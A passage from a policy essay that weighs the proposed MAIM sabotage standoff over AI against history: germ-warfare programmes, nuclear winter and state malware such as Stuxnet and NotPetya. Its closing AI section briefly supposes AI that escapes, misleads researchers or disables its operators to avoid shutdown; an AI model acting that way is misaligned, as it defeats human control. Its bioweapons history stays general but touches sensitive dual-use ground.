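In its place, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a standoff based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike data centres. To keep the standoff stable, states would make clear in advance how they might escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. According to the paper, the major AI powers are already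 close to this position because large projects are easy to find and hard to protect.

Sabotage works on governments that a threat of later punishment fails to deter. Suppose that a state sees no risk in its own AI and values an uncontested victory at 10. If rivals can wreck its project four times out of five, the expected gain from racing drops to 2, and racing has a negative expected value if the state loses more than 2.5 when its project is wrecked. To be deterred, the state must believe that rivals would sabotage its project, but it need not believe in runaway AI. Sabotage also shifts the decision about whether the project goes ahead from the most optimistic state to the most worried state that is able to intervene. That state may act because it fears an accident or because it fears that the builder will succeed and dominate it.

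Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this but doubt it would last. Sabotage can delay a project that depends on a few enormous data centres, but it does not stop the spread of better algorithms and chips, which will eventually let developers do the same work on a smaller scale. They also warn that defences may improve, possibly with the help of AI, until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes. A government might strike a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden system was being trained there, and the state it attacked might have nuclear weapons.

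## Biological weapons: who was harmed and who was deterred

In the models, a state holds back if it fears its own technology enough. The models cannot establish whether governments ever do this, and biological weapons offer the longest record on that question. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays he edited for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, Paxton (2024) cites the most comprehensive public count of biological weapons programmes. It covers 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably had one, three only considered it, and 18 probably never had one. Yet Japan is the only state known to have spread disease among people on a large scale in a modern war.

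Self-deterrence, fear of retaliation, or the possession of more useful weapons could each explain why there were so many biological weapons programmes and so little use. The Japanese, American and Soviet programmes offer some evidence about which explanation is right, because each government knew that its germs could reach its own people.

### How a germ weapon returns to its user

Modern germ weapons release a cloud of particles one to ten thousandths of a millimetre across, which stay airborne and lodge in the lungs. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, lists danger to friendly troops, long-lasting contamination, slow action and sensitivity to the weather among their main drawbacks. Wind can carry the cloud back over the attacker or past the target. Some germs persist in the soil. British scientists tested anthrax on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, in 1942 and 1943, and the government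 did not declare the island safe until 1990. A germ can also escape from a laboratory or factory in peacetime, when the only people nearby are the state's own.

Contagion differs from all of these because the harm can grow after the release. Let R be the number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune. For anthrax, R is practically zero, so the damage stops with the people who breathed in the spores. For smallpox, a reasonable illustrative value is 5. One case then leads to 5 more, those lead to 25, and the fifth round brings 3,125. If a share v of the population is immune, each patient infects only R × (1 − v) others, and the outbreak dies out once v exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is 80 per cent when R is 5. In a country where 90 per cent of people are immune, each imported case leads on average to one further case in total, but the same case could start an epidemic in a country that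 has stopped vaccinating.

A contagious weapon is therefore most dangerous to a user that cannot immunise its own people. The main agents in the three programmes differ widely in how they might come back:

| Agent | Does it pass readily between people? | Main route back to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | No | Wind, contaminated soil, laboratory escape |
| Tularaemia, brucellosis, Q fever | Rarely or never | Wind, infected animals, laboratory escape |
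| Venezuelan equine encephalitis | Not directly; mosquitoes carry it | Mosquitoes and horses |
| Cholera | Yes, mostly through water and food | Troops entering the contaminated area |
| Plague | Yes, in its pneumonic form; fleas also carry it | Refugees, rats, troops |
| Smallpox | Yes | Travellers, returning troops |

Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, in their essay for Paxton's collection, base their case for self-deterrence on the contagious end of this range, on future pathogens that scientists might engineer to be extremely lethal, transmissible and able to evade immunity. A state that released one on the far side of the world would probably infect its own citizens and leaders. Its rivals know this, so they would not believe a threat to use the weapon, and it would not deter them. They would also have no need to match the state's stockpile. The owner would be left with only the risk of accident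 or theft. Curran and Eyal propose simply explaining this to every government.

They also argue that a government prepared to expose its own leaders to a deadly plague is unlikely to care about lesser penalties, though threatening such penalties may work against weaker weapons. They contrast these pathogens with anthrax, which can leave its user unharmed. This is the redundancy claim applied to biological weapons, and it fits the opening section's rule of thumb that punishment adds most where the state's own share of the harm is small.

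Vaccines are the main difficulty, because a state could use them to protect its own people from its weapon. Curran and Eyal answer that even if a vaccine protected 97 per cent of a population, the weapon could still kill the other 3 per cent. But that assumes the germ infects and kills every unprotected person. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the unvaccinated people it infected, so even if it reached everybody, about 0.9 per cent of the population would die, and with so many people immune it would not spread far. Curran and Eyal concede that a state facing genocide might accept losing 3 per cent of its people, and that a good enough vaccine would make the weapon usable again. Better protection at home could therefore make a global catastrophe more likely.

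### Japan in China, 1940 to 1942

Japan's main germ-warfare unit, Unit 731, worked near Harbin in occupied Manchuria under the army physician Shiro Ishii and killed thousands of prisoners in its experiments. Its aircraft dropped plague-carrying fleas on Chinese cities, including Ningbo in October 1940, where about a hundred people died, and Changde in November 1941. In the summer of 1942, during a campaign in Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces, germ units spread cholera, typhoid and other diseases through wells and villages in territory the army did not intend to keep.

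Japanese troops then entered some of the contaminated area. Accounts usually say that about 10,000 fell ill and 1,700 died. Both figures come from one Japanese prisoner of war interrogated by American officers. The historian Sheldon Harris quotes the interrogation in *Factories of Death* (1994). The prisoner said he had seen the death figures at the Nanjing headquarters of the army's water-purification service, the cover name for its germ units. Most of the dead had cholera. He thought the real toll was higher, because officers habitually understated unwelcome numbers.

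The prisoner placed the disaster in the Zhejiang campaign of 1942. George Christopher and colleagues, in *Biological Warfare: A Historical Perspective* (1997), give the same numbers but attach them to the attack on Changde in 1941. The prisoner's version is more plausible, because Changde was attacked with plague fleas, not cholera, and Japanese troops did not hold the city at the time. Even so, the evidence is his memory of someone else's statistics. Cholera was also common in wartime China, so some of these soldiers may have caught it naturally rather than from Unit 731's attacks.

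If the figures are roughly right, they show blowback too large for any commander to ignore, but not that Japan bore much of the total harm. Estimates of Chinese deaths from Japanese germ warfare range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and none is firm. The 1,700 Japanese dead did not include those who had ordered the attacks, and would make up only about 8 per cent of all deaths even if the Chinese toll was as low as 20,000.

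Christopher and colleagues write that Japan ended its field trials in 1942 but continued research until the end of the war. Ishii lost command of Unit 731 that August, and some historians connect his removal with the losses in Zhejiang. But the halt was not complete. Japanese prisoners later described a cholera operation in Shandong province in 1943, though the evidence is thinner. The army kept breeding plague fleas and drew up plans to use them against American forces in the Pacific. Ishii returned to his command in 1945.

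The Japanese case therefore gives self-deterrence some support. Large-scale attacks in China became rarer after the army hurt itself, but this happened just as Ishii was leaving and the war against the United States was taking up more of Japan's resources. Fear of retaliation is an alternative explanation for Japan's restraint against the Americans. The Japanese army considered putting rinderpest, a cattle disease, on the balloons it sent towards North America, but reportedly gave up the idea because the United States might retaliate against Japanese agriculture.

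The soldiers in Zhejiang apparently did not know that their own side had used biological weapons there. Koblentz finds that biological weapons programmes generally operate under unusually strict secrecy. This secrecy weakens self-deterrence because the people who might object to a risk do not hear of it. A government can also be harmed by a weapon it fully understands if it does not tell its own army where the weapon has been used.

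### What the United States chose to build

By the late 1960s the American army had stockpiled seven biological agents, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Anthrax, tularaemia and botulinum toxin were lethal. The others were meant to disable: brucellosis, Q fever, Venezuelan equine encephalitis and a toxin from staphylococcus bacteria. The two toxins are poisons and cannot spread between people, and the living agents do not do so readily, although mosquitoes can spread Venezuelan equine encephalitis well beyond its first victims. The stockpile did not include smallpox or plague, the best-known contagious agents.

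This selection is strong evidence that blowback affects the design of weapons, but weaker evidence that it prevents their use, because American policy allowed their use for some years. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret review for the National Security Council, quotes a security plan in force from 1959 to January 1963. Under that plan, the United States would be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective, if the president decided to. In 1966 the defence secretary wrote that the president did not expect to authorise lethal agents before an enemy had used them, but he kept open the possibility of using incapacitating ones "in certain situations of national urgency". The United States was therefore at least willing to consider using biological weapons, and preferred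 those it could control better.

Accidents at home did not change this. Christopher and colleagues count 456 infections, three of them fatal, among workers at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the American programme, over the programme's history. The programme ran for a quarter of a century, and its managers treated such infections as an industrial hazard to reduce with vaccines and better equipment.

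### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the use of biological weapons in any circumstances, promised to destroy the stockpile and limited research to defence. The public reason he gave was that the weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". If that was his real reason, the most powerful state in the world gave up these weapons largely because it feared what they might do.

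The documents suggest a different order of importance.

**Nuclear weapons mattered most.** The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that the United States did not need lethal germs to deter others from using them. Koblentz adds that the country could already kill enormous numbers of civilians by other means. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

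**The next consideration was the weapons' doubtful military value.** Germs take days to work, so they are poorly suited to a moving battlefield, and the weather can spoil an attack. The army also had few ways to deliver them. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group found only eight aircraft spray devices in the inventory and no missile system that could carry germs. The biological programme cost about $35 million a year, compared with $172 million proposed for chemical warfare in the 1970 budget.

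**The third reason was fear of proliferation.** A country with little industry could make germ weapons cheaply, and the knowledge was openly available. In Koblentz's account, American officials concluded that any benefit the weapons might have for other missions was not worth making them more attractive to other states. A superpower with a nuclear arsenal had much to lose if poorer countries could buy something almost as deadly.

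**Uncontrollable effects were probably the least important** independent reason, although proliferation and control are hard to rank against each other. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed uncertain control first among its arguments against a lethal capability. But it did not call that argument the principal one, as it did with one argument on each side in its discussion of chemical weapons. It also did not raise the problem of control against incapacitating germs, although the wind carries those just as far. American officials had known about the problem for decades and had kept the programme going.

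The ranking is less clear-cut than it looks, because poor control is one cause of low military value. A cloud that drifts off course may miss the enemy or infect the attacker's own troops. Only the second is blowback, and officials who complained about unpredictable weapons rarely said which they meant.

*A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's detailed history of the decision, also stresses politics. The administration was under attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and giving up biological weapons was an easy way to improve its reputation. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's own list of causes of the controversy began with a series of accidents in testing, transport and storage. In the best known, nerve gas killed thousands of sheep in Utah in March 1968. Harm at home did help to bring about restraint here, but it did so through press coverage and pressure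 from Congress. A government that could suppress the news would have faced much less pressure.

Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had himself recommended an immediate review, according to the Office of the Historian's document collection *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. So the department that owned the weapons also started the process that ended them. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified papers, notes that neither Nixon nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentions the decision in his memoirs. The omission is easier to explain if they had given up something they scarcely wanted than if they believed they had saved their country from a plague of its own making.

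In the rule of thumb, the benefit B was already small, so even a modest expected loss was enough to tip the decision. The US case is therefore little evidence of what a government does when the benefit is large.

Renunciation also proved hard to enforce inside the government. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger's formal record of the decision, required an annual review of the remaining research. The Central Intelligence Agency kept a small stock of toxins that it should have destroyed, and Congress exposed this only in 1975. An American president could not be certain that his own officials had complied, and Moscow had even less reason to be certain.

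### Smallpox and plague in the Soviet Union

In the same review, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group predicted that "Soviet vulnerabilities would weigh heavily against Soviet initiation" of biological warfare. This comes close to the self-deterrence claim, but "vulnerabilities" could mean either that an epidemic might spread back into the Soviet Union or that the Soviet population was poorly protected against an American biological attack. The group admitted that it had no useful intelligence on whether the Soviet Union was producing or stockpiling biological weapons.

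In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no means of verification. According to Koblentz, Moscow had decided shortly after the United States renounced biological weapons to expand its own programme dramatically and develop a new generation of weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. Kenneth Alibek, its former deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, said that Soviet factories could produce smallpox by the tonne and that the programme had also made weapons from plague. Historians treat some of his figures with caution but do not doubt that the Soviet Union worked on both diseases.

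A government restrained by fear of contagion should have avoided smallpox and plague above all other germs. Even smallpox, which seems too dangerous for any state to own safely, was less dangerous to the Soviet Union because it could make vaccine in quantity and controlled who crossed its borders. Alibek described smallpox and plague as strategic weapons for distant targets such as the United States, with other germs for use closer to the front. As other countries stopped vaccinating in the 1970s and 1980s, smallpox became more dangerous to them and therefore more useful as a weapon.

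#### The outbreak at Aralsk

The Soviet Union had a warning before it signed the convention. In the summer of 1971, a young scientist fell ill on a research voyage on the Aral Sea and brought smallpox home to Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people caught the disease, and three died, a young woman and two infants, all unvaccinated. Officials sealed off the city and vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in about two weeks. They did not tell the World Health Organization, which was then trying to eradicate smallpox.

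Her ship had passed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said in 2001 that a test there had released 400 grams of smallpox and infected her. Some specialists have questioned this, since she might have caught the disease naturally at a port where the ship stopped. If Burgasov was right, a Soviet weapon infected Soviet citizens and started to spread among them. The outbreak may still have reassured the officials who knew of it, because vaccination and quarantine stopped it after ten cases.

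#### The release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in the Urals. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped the victims in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the plant. Livestock died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. Meselson's team documented at least 66 human deaths, while Alibek put the toll at 105.

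The dead included workers at a ceramics factory downwind. The national leaders who had approved the programme were about 1,400 kilometres away in Moscow. A plume in another direction might have killed many more people, but even a much worse accident would have stayed local, because anthrax does not spread from person to person. The leaders who made the decisions were therefore exposed to almost none of the harm, although nearly all of it fell within their own country.

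Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The KGB removed hospital records, and the government kept to its story until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, acknowledged that the military had been responsible. Meanwhile, the programme's managers moved much of its anthrax production, and the danger that came with it, to a new and larger plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

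Sverdlovsk is also a rare example of a crossing that nobody ordered. The accident exposed a programme that the convention prohibited, and the United States accused Moscow of a violation in 1980, but no serious penalty followed. So the case cannot show whether punishment would have restrained Moscow when the accident did not. It does show a drawback of punishing accidents, because a government that expects a penalty for admitting one has another reason to lie about it.

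Pressure from abroad eventually did slightly more than the deaths at home. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the programme. In May 1990, under British and American pressure, President Mikhail Gorbachev issued a secret order to stop Biopreparat's weapons work. According to Koblentz, General Yury Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, inserted a loophole that let him keep funding everything, then withheld the order from the directors of his institutes. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador at the time, thought the Kremlin's top leaders probably did not know everything their programme was doing. Leaders who do not know what their scientists are making have little reason to fear it, and foreign governments cannot easily threaten the subordinates who do know.

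### Did blowback prevent use or redirect it?

Supporters of the claim can point out that neither superpower ever used its biological weapons in war. The Soviet Union kept its smallpox for years without releasing it on an enemy, and Japan cut back its attacks after its own troops fell ill. On this reading, governments that build such weapons later find them too risky to use.

But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons and faced an opponent with thousands more. It had no clear occasion to use smallpox except in a general war, when fear of infection would hardly have been its main concern. The earlier test for self-deterrence was whether a government was tempted to act but held back for fear of harming itself. Apart from Japan after 1942, none of the three programmes clearly passes that test.

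The other reading, which explains more of the record, is that fear of blowback mostly steered states towards agents and targets that would not endanger their own people. German agents in the First World War infected horses and mules in enemy and neutral countries with glanders and anthrax. Japan attacked Chinese cities that its troops did not occupy, and its own troops were harmed when they moved into a contaminated area. The United States stocked agents that do not spread easily between people. The Soviet Union developed contagious agents but reserved them for targets an ocean away, and after a weapons plant poisoned a Soviet city, it moved the work to a remote site.

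Koblentz describes how an attacker can limit the danger to its own side. It can vaccinate its troops in advance, strike far from its own lines, or choose germs that are not contagious or that die quickly in the open. It can also release the germs shortly before sunrise, so that daylight soon destroys what is left. He calls it a myth that biological weapons have no military use, and notes that the number of states suspected of developing them rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002. Imprecision matters least in strategic attacks on cities, because the attacker does not mind exactly which districts the cloud reaches.

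Each of these precautions reduces the harm to the state using the weapon, and some barely reduce the harm to its enemy. If fear of its own weapon would have held a state back, vaccinating its people can remove that fear, leaving only outside punishment to restrain it.

Self-deterrence is thus strongest when a state cannot aim or contain a weapon, or immunise its own people against it. Curran and Eyal may well be right about such a pathogen. None of the three programmes is known to have relied on one, so their argument is historically untested. They also assume that vaccines will not catch up, but a determined government would spend heavily to develop them.

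### How far the likeness to AI goes

The comparison with AI is reasonable in several respects. An AI system that could copy itself between networks might spread well beyond its first target, as self-spreading malware already does. Its reach would be hard to predict, and a developer could not safely release it to find out. States have a similar problem with germ weapons, whose effects, Koblentz notes, they cannot realistically test without experimenting on people on a massive scale. In both fields an accident can happen at home and in peacetime, and the people running the programme may be the only ones who know how it happened.

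The Soviet record is especially discouraging because secrecy let officials hide both the cause of the accident and the continuing danger. If an AI developer could conceal how its system had escaped, political leaders might go on believing that the risk was low even after their own country had suffered some of the harm.

The clearest difference between biological weapons and AI is the size of the benefit. Biological weapons had no civilian use, so Nixon could give them up while keeping vaccine research and the other benefits of biotechnology. Governments expect AI to raise incomes, advance science and strengthen their armed forces, and the same system may do all three. The United States also had a substitute for germ weapons in 1969, because it had nuclear weapons. A government that believes a rival's superintelligence could neutralise its nuclear arsenal will see no substitute for building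 a superintelligence of its own. The temptation, B, is therefore far larger for AI, and a level of fear that was enough to end the American germ programme might not slow an AI programme at all.

A pathogen can mutate and evolve resistance to a drug, but it does not pursue goals, and it does not try to escape the laboratory or mislead the people who study it. Anthrax is not contagious, whoever releases it, so states could reduce the danger by choosing it. They could not rely on choosing a safe kind of AI in the same way if the system could form plans its operators had not foreseen.

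Self-deterrence could be stronger for AI than it was for germs. An AI that acted against its operators would have reason to disable them early, because they would be best placed to shut it down, and distance or a vaccine would not protect its owner. But it is still disputed whether a runaway system would behave like that, and a skeptical government can treat AI as the Soviet Union treated smallpox, as a hazard that good containment keeps away from home.

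## Nuclear winter and self-spreading malware

A government that accepted the risk of germ weapons may have doubted that they could harm its own country, or it may have expected other people to suffer. The history of germ weapons does not separate these explanations, but nuclear winter and self-spreading malware help to do so. A severe nuclear winter would ruin the attacker along with everyone else, so the question is whether officials believed it could happen. Nobody doubts that malware can spread beyond its target, but most of the damage has been outside the country that wrote it.

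### How burning cities could starve the attacker

Nuclear winter is a long spell of cold and darkness that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. The explosions set cities on fire, and the burning buildings and fuel give off soot that absorbs sunlight. The effect depends on how high the soot rises. Rain removes it fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere. In the stratosphere it can stay for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered. The sun heats the soot and lifts it further, while winds carry it around the world. The land below cools, less rain falls and crops fail. The smoke is most likely to reach the stratosphere if separate fires merge into a firestorm, a blaze intense enough to draw in wind from every side.

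Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published the first full estimate of nuclear winter in *Science* in December 1983. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers cooled the land to about −20°C within a month, and temperatures stayed below normal for 300 days. They thought 100 megatons might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) lists the main criticisms. The 1983 model was one-dimensional, so it had no oceans to moderate the cold, and it handled rain's removal of smoke poorly. Better models in the early 1990s still found that land would cool by 10 to 20 degrees on average.

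Fear of nuclear winter is self-deterrence in the narrow sense, because smoke from the enemy's burning cities cools the attacker's farmland whether or not the enemy fires back. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, conclude that an attack by either the United States or Russia could be suicidal, even with the smaller arsenals allowed under the New START treaty.

Their argument matters most for a first strike meant to destroy an enemy's missiles before it can launch them. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to do this to Russia or China with a reasonable chance of success. Toon replied that such conclusions rest on misunderstandings of nuclear winter (University of Colorado Boulder, 2009). But a strike confined to remote missile silos would burn much less than a strike on cities, so whether a first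 strike would be suicidal depends on its targets.

### Estimates of the dead

In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues gave the most widely quoted estimate of the death toll: more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, note that most of the victims would live in countries that were not bombed.

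If five billion people died, including every American, Americans would make up less than 7 per cent of the deaths. The country's share of the harm would be small even though it had lost its whole population.

Scientists still disagree about how serious the danger is. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war in which India and Pakistan exploded a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, and found no nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a fire unlike those a nuclear attack would start in a dense city. A team at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, then found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but one that didn't last as long as Toon's group had predicted.

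The National Academies committee proposed four wars for future studies, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did not try to settle the argument with its own model. It found that scientists know little about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, how high the soot would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. Uncertainty about crops, trade and human behaviour adds to these unknowns. The committee concluded that nobody can yet predict the precise consequences of any particular war. It also found that many older studies had assumed far larger exchanges than today's arsenals allow.

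The estimate of five billion deaths assumes 4,400 explosions, more than twice as many as in the largest war the committee considered, so it is better read as a bad case than as a forecast. But the committee did not find that the danger was small.

### Whether the finding changed any war plans

American government scientists took the danger seriously from the start. In August 1983, four months before the *Science* article, a team at Livermore completed an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. The team found that smoke could block 90 per cent of the sunlight reaching the northern hemisphere and cool the interiors of continents by up to 30 degrees. It stressed the uncertainties but considered its results broadly in line with those of Sagan's group. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reproduces the National Security Archive's account of the study.

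Congress then required the defence secretary to explain what the finding meant for policy. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that a nuclear war might cool the planet but put far more weight on what was unknown. For instance, one Pentagon-funded study of wildfires had found 30 to 300 times less smoke than Sagan's group had assumed. Weinberger called the existing policies of deterrence, arms control and missile defence "fundamentally sound" and said it was too early to design measures against climatic effects.

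Weinberger also strongly disagreed with the self-deterrence argument, which held that fear of a climatic catastrophe would itself stop Soviet leaders from attacking and that the United States could therefore relax its own threats. He said Americans could not know what Soviet leaders believed about the climate or how that belief would affect them in a crisis. His objection applies equally to any state that is asked to rely on a rival's fear of the rival's own AI.

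He pointed out that the United States did not target populations as such and had cut its arsenal's total explosive power to about a quarter of its earlier level over some twenty years. But most of that reduction came before anyone had studied the smoke. Scouras and his co-authors attribute the lower yields and smaller arsenals to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War.

Other officials and advisers thought the finding called for changes. J. J. Gertler, a RAND analyst, wrote in January 1985 that the United States should avoid striking cities and forests, use smaller weapons, and work out each explosion's "boomerang effect" on its own territory before ordering it. Malhotra and Jaworek, who describe his paper, report that some Pentagon and NATO officials privately recognised how much the research could affect nuclear policy but played it down in public. The White House science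 adviser called Weinberger's report "mostly mush". Congress asked for a fuller one, and the 1986 version again stressed the uncertainty. That year GAO, Congress's auditing office, found no consensus that policy needed to change.

Malhotra and Jaworek find that the prospect of nuclear winter has had no evident effect on American policy for using nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) concludes that apparently no nuclear state has changed its war plans to account for nuclear winter. Governments keep those plans secret, so both conclusions rest on the documents they have released.

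The Soviet government immediately and publicly accepted the theory and used it to attack American policy. Weinberger considered this pure propaganda. He had an interest in saying so, but Scouras and colleagues also find no record that Soviet officials reconsidered their own weapons or strategy. A declassified American intelligence assessment, posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, was more cautious. Its analysts thought they understood Soviet research fairly well but did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the prospect of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act, but little evidence from the 1980s supports him.

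Both sides of the American debate used the science to support policies they already favoured. Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* describes how hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear options, newer weapons and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control. Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. At a congressional hearing he said he would give Weinberger's report a D if a student handed it in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan.

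### Other reasons for ignoring the danger

Besides disbelief, another possible explanation is that nuclear winter added little to the deterrent, because the superpowers already expected a nuclear attack to bring nuclear retaliation. Suppose a government values the gain from an attack at 10 and the loss of its country at 200. If retaliation is 90 per cent certain, the expected loss is 180. A further 2 per cent chance of a ruinous winter raises that only to 180.4, because the winter adds to the loss only if retaliation has not already destroyed the country.

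The result would be different for a government that thought it could destroy nearly all the enemy's missiles first. If it put the chance of retaliation at 4 per cent, its expected loss would be 8, and it would attack. Adding the same 2 per cent chance of nuclear winter would raise the expected loss to almost 12, and it would not attack. Any chance of nuclear winter above about 1 per cent would be enough to deter it. Weinberger quoted Pentagon advisers who could rule out neither months of frost nor the absence of any long-term effect. He used that uncertainty as a reason to leave policy alone, but it is a strong reason for caution for a government contemplating a first strike.

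Officials also had a reason not to look worried. Scouras and colleagues point out that each nuclear power benefits if only its rival fears nuclear winter. If Moscow thought Washington feared nuclear winter, it might doubt that Washington would retaliate, and so be bolder in a crisis. A state that openly feared its own AI could likewise embolden a rival that did not share the fear.

Neither explanation accounts well for the neglect of Gertler's precautions. If deterrence failed, American warheads would add to the smoke over American farms, so choosing targets that burned less would have protected any survivors. Planners could have made the change in secret, without looking weak to Moscow. If officials had feared for their own harvests, that fear should have shown in their choice of targets, but the released documents contain no sign of it. Doubt and institutional habit probably explain the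 neglect better than strategy.

### Where the damage from state malware fell

Malware is software written to break into computers or damage them, and some of it copies itself from one machine to the next. Governments have suffered from their own self-spreading code often enough to show how the harm is divided between them and others. The table lists three attacks and EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the second and third attacks used.

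| Code | Probable maker | Spread | Estimated losses | Part that fell on the maker's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | United States and Israel | About 100,000 computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran | About 1,000 Iranian centrifuges; no reliable figure in money | About 1 per cent of infected computers were in the United States; no known serious damage |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | Hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries | Up to about $4 billion | No figure; probably close to nothing |
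| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military intelligence | More than 60 countries; 80 per cent of affected systems in Ukraine | More than $10 billion | No figure |
| EternalBlue, used in both 2017 attacks | US National Security Agency (NSA) | As for WannaCry and NotPetya | As for WannaCry and NotPetya | About 15 per cent of NotPetya's losses, counting only three large American companies |

#### Stuxnet

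Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making it. Its makers limited the danger to bystanders by having the code physically damage only equipment set up like that at Natanz. It still escaped from the plant and reached companies around the world. The American oil company Chevron found it on its network in 2010 and said it had done no harm.

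David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that after the code escaped, President Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down. They decided to continue, and new versions followed. The government knew it had lost control of its code and kept using it, which was reasonable from its point of view because the escaped code was doing little damage at home.

#### WannaCry

WannaCry locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment. In December 2017 the American government blamed North Korea for the attack, the technology magazine eWeek reported. In England the attack disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. The British health department later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million.

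The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, so the benefit B, as defined in the opening section, was tiny compared with the total harm H of perhaps $4 billion. If North Korea had borne even a thousandth of that harm, about $4 million, its losses would have far exceeded the ransom. No figure for its actual losses has been published, but the country has very few computers connected to the internet. Some analysts suspect that the code got out before it was finished, which would make the attack an accident caused by the carelessness of a party that had almost nothing to lose.

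North Korea's hackers carried on even after the United States charged and sanctioned one of them in 2018. They put much of their effort into stealing cryptocurrency, which rewards stealth and pays far better. American authorities blamed them for a single theft of about $1.5 billion in February 2025.

#### The American tool behind both attacks

Other governments, not the NSA, released WannaCry and NotPetya. They used EternalBlue, an NSA tool, within weeks of its publication in April 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and some of its officials had worried about what would happen if it got loose. The agency knowingly accepted that risk because the tool was so good at gathering intelligence.

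NotPetya cost the drug company Merck about $870 million, FedEx $400 million and the food company Mondelēz $188 million, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*. These three American companies alone bore roughly 15 per cent of the $10 billion total. The agency itself paid none of it, so the people who had decided to keep the flaw secret bore a much smaller share of the harm than their country did.

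The NSA had apparently warned Microsoft once it knew of the theft, since a fix was available a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding when agencies should tell a manufacturer about a flaw, and in January 2020 the NSA publicly reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. Harm at home probably contributed to this greater openness, along with public embarrassment and pressure from technology companies, but the NSA did not stop collecting hacking tools.

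#### NotPetya

NotPetya's makers spread it through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The malware was designed to destroy data, though it looked like ransomware. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, places 80 per cent of the affected systems in Ukraine. Much of the financial loss occurred elsewhere, because the malware spread abroad from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies through their internal networks. Fortune (2018) reported that the Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

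Russia was hit too. EuRepoC (2023), a European project that records cyberattacks, lists Rosneft, the country's biggest oil producer, among the victims, and the Russian state news agency TASS reported attacks on dozens of energy, telecommunications and financial companies in Russia and Ukraine. These infections were slightly useful to the Russian government, which pointed to them when it denied responsibility.

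Nobody has published a total for Russia's losses, so its share of the total damage is unknown. Rosneft said at the time that its oil production had continued. Even if Russian companies lost $500 million, which is a high guess, Russia's share would be 5 per cent.

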